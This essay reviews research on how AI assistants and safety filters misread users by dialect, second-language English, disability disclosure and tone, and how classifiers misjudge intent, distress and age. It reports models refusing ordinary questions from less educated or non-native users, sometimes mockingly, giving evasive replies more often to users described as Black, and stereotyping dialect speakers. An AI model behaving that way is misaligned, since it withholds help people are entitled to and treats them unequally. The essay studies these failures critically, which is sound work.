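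The newer models that Gupta and Buryi tested, GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly changed their format and tone when given a neurodivergent profile. They used more headings and fewer words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which fell from about two per answer to under 0.5. The profiles also stated how the user liked to receive information, so the models may simply have followed those preferences. Scores for stereotyping and infantilizing were close to zero, which Gupta and Buryi take as a sign that the models are not broadly patronizing. But the two AI judges agreed no better than chance on either measure, and no autistic people rated the answers.

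In one test question, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. When instructed not to advise masking, both models replied that the user didn't need to act normal and suggested ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic people would welcome that reply. But someone who has decided that blending in is the safest way to keep a job might find that the assistant has again put a general view of what is good for autistic people ahead of their request.

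Memory can also affect how a model reads other people. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a stored profile of the user. The questions are about other people, such as what a man called Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The user's circumstances don't affect the right answer, but adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the user was privileged and 77% when the user was disadvantaged. The study did not test the effect of autism, and its models are now old. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark study, also found that models often apply stored preferences where they don't belong. Mainstream models were 40 to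 90 percentage points less accurate than people at judging when and how to use them.

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, heard about similar problems from 12 disabled adults who use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven welcomed the assistants' memory because it saved them from explaining their needs repeatedly. But remembering a disability evidently doesn't ensure that an assistant will apply it in the right place. One participant, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. It now ends its reminders to drink water by suggesting that the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. An assistant also told this participant to get up and take a walk.

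Not all the unwelcome advice was overprotective. In a study of 12 people, one participant with an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it told them in effect to get better at taking criticism. Many participants avoided labels and described what they needed for the task, such as a document read out word for word. Only one of the 12 reported autism or another form of neurodivergence, but several of the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed also preferred describing relevant traits or needs to simply saying that they were autistic. Nobody appears to have tested whether an autism disclosure stored from an earlier conversation changes advice as much as one in the question itself.

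## How dialect and second-language English change an assistant's answers

People can reveal their background without stating it. A user might leave out "the" because their first language has no articles, or write "she be working Sundays", which in African American English means she usually works on Sundays. Researchers test whether such users get worse help by sending a model the same request twice, changing only the wording or the description of the user, and comparing the answers.

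If the answers differ consistently over many of these matched pairs, the change must have caused the difference, because nothing else varied. But the method works only if both versions mean the same thing. It also can't measure how large the difference is for real users, because researchers often write one version themselves or have a model write it, and the result can be a caricature. Researchers also can't tell what went wrong just from seeing a worse answer.

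### Words, purposes and stereotypes

Suppose someone writes to a health assistant, "My chest is killing me, no cap." The assistant might not know that "no cap" is slang for "no lie". It might understand the words but misread the writer's purpose, taking the message for a joke and suggesting rest. Or it might assume from the slang that the writer is a teenager and give a simplified answer based on a stereotype.

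All of these mistakes can produce the same bad answer, so researchers need comparisons to tell them apart. If the answer gets worse when only the description of the user changes, the cause can't be greater difficulty understanding the question. If dialect worsens answers more than random typing errors do, unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain it. Mistakes about the user's purpose are the hardest to isolate, because a model may infer that purpose from the user's group. It might treat a question about nuclear power as suspicious only because the user is Iranian.

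### How models describe the speaker

The best-known test of this kind is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted a method from speech research, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the original and "feel too real" in the translation. The researchers gave both versions to 12 models and measured which words each model was likely to use to describe the writer.

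GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant", even though the tweets didn't mention the writer's race. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Training on human ratings seems to have improved what models write about African Americans when the group is named, without changing the traits they associate with the dialect.

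*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024 preprint) describes imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because no court works like this and the models are now old.

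The experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause. Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text did not account for the pattern, so the models weren't simply reacting to anything non-standard. Larger models predicted African American English text better, which suggests that they understood it better, but they also stereotyped its speakers more strongly. Failure to understand the words therefore can't be the main explanation.

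In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same tweets to test three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They tended to rate the tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate and as more aggressive. The gap grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Part of that growth may come from the set-up, because two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect, while real applicants differ in many other ways.

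Naming the dialect also widened the gap, whereas naming African Americans had produced flattering descriptions in the earlier experiment. These results may be compatible, because naming a dialect is different from naming a group of people. Kondapally and colleagues also asked for ratings of the tweet's content rather than its author, and calling a casual tweet unsophisticated is less serious than calling its writer stupid.

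The problem extends beyond American dialects. Kondapally and colleagues describe research by Bui and others in which models judged some German dialects more negatively than Standard German. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested models' judgements about housing and included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They conclude that the models' bias depends on both the race a dialect suggests and the dialect's prestige.

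### Fewer right answers in dialect

These models were only describing writers, and an unflattering description may not lead to a worse answer. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured answers directly, using 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard American English and African American English. The table shows how often some of the models it tested were right when they reasoned step by step.

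| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |

All eight models in the experiment did worse in African American English. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, an increase of about a third. The gap has evidently not closed as models have improved.

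Yang argues that models recognize the two versions as equivalent. A program that scores similarity of meaning gave the tweets and their translations an average of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But this program was not one of the models that answered the problems, and a model could still misread a detail in texts that score 0.92. For example, if a problem says that Maria "be baking" twelve loaves on Saturdays, a model that takes this to mean a single Saturday will get the monthly total wrong, even if it understands the rest.

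Neither strange spelling nor the way models divide up words seems to explain the accuracy gap. In nine smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while random typing errors, even with 15% of the characters missing, and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Language models read text in chunks, and dialect spellings often break into more chunks than standard ones, but the gap remained when Yang made the models read one character at a time.

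Lack of relevant training data is a more promising explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and others that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Filters meant to remove low-quality or toxic text had removed a disproportionate amount of it. Before any training on human ratings, all nine of Yang's models predicted African American English less well than standard English. This is consistent with the models failing to understand its grammar. But Yang could also identify the dialect from a model's internal state with at least 99% accuracy, so the models had the information they would need to apply a stereotype. The experiment doesn't show whether they used it.

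Some published accuracy gaps between English dialects are exaggerated. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) gave models quiz questions in several dialects. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, its accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. Counting only these questions exaggerates the loss, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses and the model would get some of those questions wrong after any rewording, even in standard English. Accuracy also fell across all questions, but by less.

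Recognizing a dialect is a separate skill from understanding it. A person can follow a Canadian's question without knowing that the speaker is Canadian, though recognition may help with an ambiguous word, for a model as for a human listener. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to tell which variety of English a user was writing. It also claims that a model that can't do this can't reliably understand the request, which goes too far.

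Current models can be good at spotting dialect features in real conversations. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested three model set-ups on 100 excerpts from recorded speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning detected five grammatical features best, scoring 0.91 out of 1. When it had to continue the conversation, it used the least African American English of the three. This would be a fault in a model meant to imitate a speaker, but an assistant can understand a dialect without replying in it, and some users would find the imitation insulting.

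Models may fail to understand more often in languages with less training text. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes commercial translation systems that struggled with expressions from central Vietnam because developers had trained them mainly on the northern standard. Rewriting the text in standard Vietnamese first can improve the results, but those results then don't show whether the model could have understood the original.

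### Changing only the description of the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each question. They varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin while keeping the questions the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 each answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

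All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers. Accuracy fell less on the science questions, and GPT-4's drops there were not statistically significant. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

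Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

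Difficulty understanding the questions can't explain these refusals, because the model answered the same questions for other users. The remark about the village is plainly a stereotype, but other refusals are harder to classify. Claude withheld answers about nuclear power, weapons and drugs from less educated users from Iran or Russia, perhaps as a precaution against harmful use. But it also withheld answers about anatomy and women's health, where harmful use is difficult to imagine.

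Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biographies were exaggerated. Few people describe their village before asking a science question, but an assistant with a memory may have stored such details. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about assistants in late 2026.

Haq and Saldías compared stating an identity with writing in a dialect. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Some requests began with a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others had no profile and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma often did, and 98% of its refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

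| How the user appeared to Gemma | Evasive replies | Share of about 2,200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Profile says Black | 630 | 29% |
| Profile says White or Singaporean (average) | 424 | 19% |
| African American English, no profile | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no profile | 16 | 1% |

The average for the White and Singaporean profiles comes from subtracting the other published counts from the total. It shows that much of the increase came from adding any profile at all. In the researchers' statistical model, saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the likelihood of evasion by a further 7.5 percentage points. This increase must come from the stated race, because the rest of the request was the same.

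Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate for dialect a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. The counts don't support that description for African American English, because users who wrote in standard English without a profile got slightly fewer evasive replies than those who wrote in African American English. The instructions in dialect were also artificial ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the sentence to complete was always in standard English, so the experiment barely tests understanding.

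When a model evades by asking for the full prompt, the cause may be a failure to recognize the unfinished sentence as the task rather than caution about race. Either way, the user has to explain again, and someone with the Black profile would have had to do so more than six times as often as someone who gave no profile.

### Asking for help in a second language

Many people use an assistant because they find English hard to write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help, mostly for tasks such as editing or summarizing, and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill. Each translation had a level from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). 34 open models answered 5,000 of these prompts, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

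The answers rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes but tended to copy weak organization and limited vocabulary, so a user who asked for help with an email might get a correct but clumsy one. A one-level increase in a skill that affected quality raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 from using a model ten times as large.

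Content and mechanics mattered most. The lowest content level called for vague, underdeveloped ideas, so these prompts may have left out information the model needed. Any reader would give a poorer answer to a vaguer request, whoever wrote it. Two human checks are only somewhat reassuring. Reviewers scored 100 translations at 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, and the rating model's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.55.

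In a separate comparison of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly lower ratings, so grammatical mistakes alone don't seem to be the main problem. The results best fit the explanation that the assistant didn't get enough information from the words. They give no particular reason to suspect that it stereotyped foreigners, though the experiment couldn't rule that out.

A user can often fix a poor first answer by explaining more, but this takes time, and the user has to explain in the language that caused the trouble. Zhou and colleagues tested only first answers, so they couldn't measure how many extra messages people need. They also tested only English prompts, so their results don't show whether the same users would do better writing in Chinese.

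Some people with limited English feel well understood. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) reports on a handful of workers who tried a chatbot called Sophia. Four of them, more than half the group, said they could communicate effectively despite short or ungrammatical messages, and several were surprised by how much it could infer. One had trouble with the English words in its replies. The workers couldn't compare their answers with those a fluent speaker would have received, so they may have been well understood and still got less useful help. But feeling understood is a large part of the help for someone who wants emotional support.

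### When tone changes medical advice

Wrong advice does more harm than a clumsy email, especially if the user has no reason to doubt it. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages but kept the medical facts. They made nine kinds of change, including typing errors, extra blank space, hesitant wording, dramatic or slangy wording, and different or missing gender markers. The study covered more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. The researchers then used four models, including GPT-4, to recommend whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive a resource such as a lab test.

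According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models recommended that patients manage their condition at home 7% to 9% more often after the changes. Colourful language had the largest effect. Erring toward home care is dangerous because a patient who stays at home with a serious illness may come to more harm than one who makes an unnecessary visit.

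The likely cause differs from one change to another. Extra blank space doesn't alter any words or reveal much about the writer's purpose, so its effect looks like fragility in the model. Dramatic language may lead a model to misread the patient's purpose by treating the description as exaggeration. Researchers could check this by asking the model to rate the severity of the pain before asking what the patient should do.

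The models also made about 7% more errors for women, even after the researchers removed all gender cues. The models may have inferred the patient's gender from the writing and applied a stereotype, and Gourabathina and colleagues did find differences by inferred gender. But men and women may also have written about different illnesses, some harder to judge.

Comparing models with doctors helps show whether a change in style should matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models' treatment recommendations changed more with gender and style than clinicians' did. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared five models with clinicians, found that gender cues hardly affected the clinicians. Tone affected them somewhat more, but much less than it affected most of the models. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether the patient needed a visit fell from 95.3% at baseline to 73.6% when messages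 used colourful language.

That drop of nearly 22 points may overstate the effect of tone, because the researchers had versions with a changed tone for only two of their sets of patient messages, so the two figures don't cover all the same patients. MedGemma, a model built for medical use, showed an average difference of only 2.4 points when the tone changed, and it was more accurate than at baseline in three of six comparisons. Sensitivity to tone is evidently avoidable, although a model that gives the same advice in every tone is useful only if the advice is right.

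## When safety systems misjudge intent, distress or age

AI safety systems estimate things that users seldom state, such as whether they mean harm, are in crisis or are children. These systems combine the assistant's own training with separate programs, called classifiers or filters, that scan conversations for signs of danger. A system that misjudges a user may withhold an answer, display a helpline number, move an adult into a version for teenagers or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

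A false flag is a harmless message or user that a safety system treats as dangerous, at risk or under age. A miss is the opposite error, where the system fails to detect a real danger. Unfamiliar ways of speaking can cause both errors.

### What happens after a flag

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to look for signs of violence in what people write to ChatGPT. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations in context because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen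 Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

Safety systems usually respond more gently to signs of distress. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations with its assistant, Claude, for possible suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with places to find human support. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the banner too, but this does little harm because the novelist can ignore it.

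Other responses involve people the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A reviewer checks each case first, ideally within an hour, and the alert doesn't include the conversation. OpenAI accepts that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

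### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false flags when harmful messages are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 messages in a million are harmful and a filter catches 90 of them. It also flags a small share of the 999,900 harmless messages. The table compares false-flag rates of 1% and 3%.

| | 1% false-flag rate | 3% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 90 |
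| Harmless messages flagged | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Flags for each harmful message caught | 112 | 334 |

In the first column, more than 99% of the filter's flags are wrong, even though it classifies 99% of harmless messages correctly. As in the blunt-message model, the result depends heavily on how common harmful intent is.

Suppose the false-flag rate is 3% for a minority who send 2% of the messages and 1% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 1.04%, which again hides a difference that members of the minority would notice. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate and a 95% chance at the 3% rate. In practice, the flags would probably be concentrated among people who write about illness, violence or other sensitive subjects.

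Real figures for distress are less extreme but lead to the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. If a filter caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, only about 4% of the messages it flagged would contain such signs. OpenAI compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. The company did not publish its actual false-flag rate with these estimates.

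The estimate of 0.05% is uncertain for the same reason. A system that wrongly counted one harmless message in 2,000 as suicidal would produce an estimate of about 0.05% even if nobody were suicidal. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

Human reviewers can discard false flags before anyone calls the police, but they need time to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. At the 3% rate in the example, reviewers would have to read 334 messages to find one harmful one, and a person in danger could be left waiting while they read the other 333. Fewer false flags would therefore help people in danger as well as those wrongly flagged.

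### Hate-speech filters and dialect

The best-known evidence of unequal false flags comes from research on hate speech filters, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The models had learned the bias partly from people. When Sap's team told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A human reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may therefore repeat the filter's mistake.

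In Sap's later research, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would tend to make both kinds of error, silencing Black users and leaving them less protected from abuse.

Some newer filters still score African American English as more toxic than standard English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that its average score for African American English was 1.8 times as high. This doesn't mean it would produce 1.8 times as many false flags, because that also depends on the threshold for flagging. A filter that flags only scores above 0.5, for example, would treat scores of 0.01 and 0.018 the same. Ghimire therefore puts much of the blame on the threshold people choose.

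Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests into five English dialects, then ran the originals and the rewrites through several safety filters. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak. One of these requests was for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The filter put the probability that this request was unsafe at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

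The filter seems to react to features of particular dialects, not to unfamiliar spelling or to every departure from standard English. Random typing errors changed the rate of false flags by less than half a percentage point. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English, and for Jamaican English it fell to 8.0%.

OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error. It flagged almost no harmless requests in any dialect, but caught only 26.9% of the harmful ones in African American English, compared with 30.0% in standard English. This is a small loss of protection, and typing errors alone caused about a third of it. The experiment is good evidence that filters can fail in different directions, but real speakers may face larger or smaller gaps, because a model wrote all the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them.

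### Recognizing hate in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors for five openly available filters, using test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows the results for a small and a large version of the same filter, Qwen3Guard, in four of the eleven languages.

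| Language | False flags, small | False flags, large | Hate missed, small | Hate missed, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 48.9% | 30.5% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

The large filter misses 77% of the hate that it should catch in Hindi. It also flags little harmless Hindi speech, because it flags little Hindi of any kind, so an evaluator who checked only for false flags would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. Hindi speakers who write in Latin letters, as many do online, are less likely to be wrongly silenced but much more likely to be left unprotected from hate.

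The sentences were clear enough for native speakers to judge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, individual native speakers scored 0.92 in Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic, while the large filter scored 0.54 and 0.59. The differences between languages are also too large to be due to chance. The large filter's rate of missed hate differs by over 68 points between its best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and were tested on 100 sentences each, the gap would typically be about 9 points.

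Sabadin and colleagues blame both kinds of error on judging messages by their words instead of by what they do. They give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sister planning a surprise present. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers haven't tested whether a system designed around behaviour would do better. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Qwen3Guard is meant to judge requests to an AI assistant, and the team used it for something else. Their results also don't show how the filters in ChatGPT or Claude perform.

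### Distress that doesn't sound like distress

There is much less evidence about who goes unnoticed in a crisis. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models handled explicit statements about suicide but struggled with indirect ones. The researchers worked mainly in English and warned that people may express suicidal thoughts differently in other languages and cultures. Someone who has learned to describe despair as tiredness or a heavy chest might never use the words a classifier detects.

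*Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how specialized detection models, often trained on people who share a language and culture, generalize poorly to others. It proposes extracting signs of risk in a form that works in both Chinese and English. This could help with vocabulary, but a translated sign is useful only if people in the other culture show it when they are at risk. Neither paper measures how well current assistants recognize distress in different cultures.

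The companies' own results are encouraging but don't show who gets misread. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. These tests measured Claude's replies, not the separate classifier that triggers the banner, and Anthropic gave no results by language, dialect or neurotype. The single messages were also synthetic, so they may not include the ways of expressing distress that are hardest to recognize.

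OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. But clinicians who rated responses to sensitive conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If clinicians often disagree about what makes a good response, the 91% score partly depends on whose judgement OpenAI chose. Users may disagree too, since one person may find a helpline number caring and another may think it means the assistant has stopped listening.

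Safety systems can also fail when users talk openly about danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. The testers talked openly about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The tests don't show whether the classifier missed the danger or the reviewers dismissed it or acted too slowly.

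Parental alerts may also depend on where a family lives. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that alerts varied across four countries in a test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate. The cause could be language, local rules, staffing or chance. Users can't easily find out, because chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, as Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, points out. It adds that many people rely on these chatbots as their main or only source of mental health support.

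### Guessing who is a child

ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. The prediction can override a birth date the user has given. If OpenAI is unsure, it gives the user the more restricted version.

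That version limits subjects such as graphic violence, romantic role play, self-harm and unhealthy dieting. Adults can prove their age to another company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would always have a fast, simple way to do this. According to its later help page, verification isn't available for every account, though adults moved into the teenage version by a new prediction can verify at any time.

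The only published error rate among these sources is for children the system mistakes for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a rate of about 12% at times. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, about 12 million children would miss the extra protections at that rate. The system may have improved since.

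This figure doesn't measure how many adults the system mistakes for children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system makes this mistake and that some adults resent having to hand over personal details to correct it. OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025) records the same problem with YouTube's system. Neither gives a rate, but even a 1% error rate would put a million of every 100 million adults in the teenage version.

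These errors probably affect some people more than others, because the signals measure habits rather than age. A 40-year-old who has gone back to school, for example, may ask for homework help every afternoon. OpenAI uses several signals, which should prevent some of these mistakes, but an adult with an unusual routine and a new account could still look young on most of them.

Misjudging a user's age can also affect how a system responds to violence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits on information that could be misused for users it predicts are under 18, even if nothing in their conversations suggests violent intent. An adult historian mistaken for a teenager could then get less information about weapons without having written anything suspicious.

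Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.ai, so an adult mistaken for a minor could lose their account. If a user says they are under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025, it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of youth. An explicit statement such as "I'm 14" is fairly good evidence, but a classifier that relies on subtler signs is more likely to confuse a child's writing with that of some adults, including people who are still learning English.

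### What is missing for autistic users

None of the company documents or filter tests described here gives error rates for judging autistic users' intent, distress or age. The reasons to expect errors in both directions are only hypotheses.

An autistic person with an intense interest in poisons or plane crashes might ask dozens of detailed questions about them. OpenAI looks for patterns across long conversations because some risks become clear only over time, and these questions could look like preparation for harm. An adult who writes mainly about cartoons might seem younger than they are. These examples can't show that autistic people receive more false flags overall, since many autistic people have no such interests and many non-autistic people do.

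I worry more about systems missing real distress. An autistic person with alexithymia, who struggles to put feelings into words, might describe a crisis in the same flat style they use for everything else, reporting that they have stopped eating and given away their cat. A classifier that had learned to associate danger with emotional language could miss this, although one that based its output on the reported facts might do better than a human listener who relied on tone.

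These questions are hard to study with ordinary usage data because companies usually don't know which users are autistic. Recording this would create a privacy risk, especially if the company can refer users to the police.

### The case for caution

A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the filter in the invented example becomes more tolerant of unusual phrasing. Its false-flag rate falls from 3% to 1%, but it catches only 80 harmful messages per million messages instead of 90. If each message comes from a different person, about 20,000 fewer people get a false flag, or about 2,000 for each additional harmful message the filter misses.

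Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. Showing 2,000 unnecessary helpline banners may well be acceptable if it reaches one more person in a crisis, but few people would accept 2,000 unnecessary police visits for the same result. A company can therefore reasonably set a low threshold for showing the banner and a much higher one for reporting someone to the police.

The threshold for reporting a user to the police can be too high. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026), in June 2025 the company's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would report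 the same account today.

The automated system worked in this case, and the reviewers made the decision that mattered. It's easy to see in hindsight which account they should have reported, but criteria flexible enough to include that account will also include people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of them will be people whose dark jokes or blunt talk about anger a reviewer misunderstood. A report can have serious consequences. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

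Companies also face legal pressure not to miss a crisis. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding. People who receive a needless banner are much less likely to sue, so a company that responded only to lawsuits would probably flag too much.

Another problem with allowances for particular groups is that anyone can claim them. A filter can't check whether a user is autistic or still learning English. If people who mean harm make such claims as often as people who don't, a claim isn't evidence of intent either way. If claims reliably lowered suspicion, people who mean harm would have a reason to make them more often. So a company can't safely allow a request just because the user makes such a claim. It can still use the claim to interpret an ambiguous sentence, particularly when the rest of the conversation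 is consistent with it and the request wouldn't help anyone do harm.

However, a better filter can protect people more while silencing fewer of them. In English and Spanish, the large version of Qwen3Guard missed less hate and gave fewer false flags than the small one. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which the filters handle worst, the large version gave fewer false flags but missed more hate, so the trade-off remained.

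Appeals can correct some false flags, but they are a poor guide to how many there are. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals between July and December 2025. The reversals are about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because many people with a good case may never appeal, and Anthropic may turn down some who do. Appealing also means explaining oneself in writing to a stranger, which is likely to be hardest for people whose writing the system misread.

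## Ways to reduce misreading, and what they have achieved

Most communication training in this area teaches autistic people to follow the majority's conventions. If misunderstanding is mutual, training non-autistic people should help too, and two recent AI systems try to train them. Other remedies change the assistant by giving it more information about the user or having it ask the user questions.

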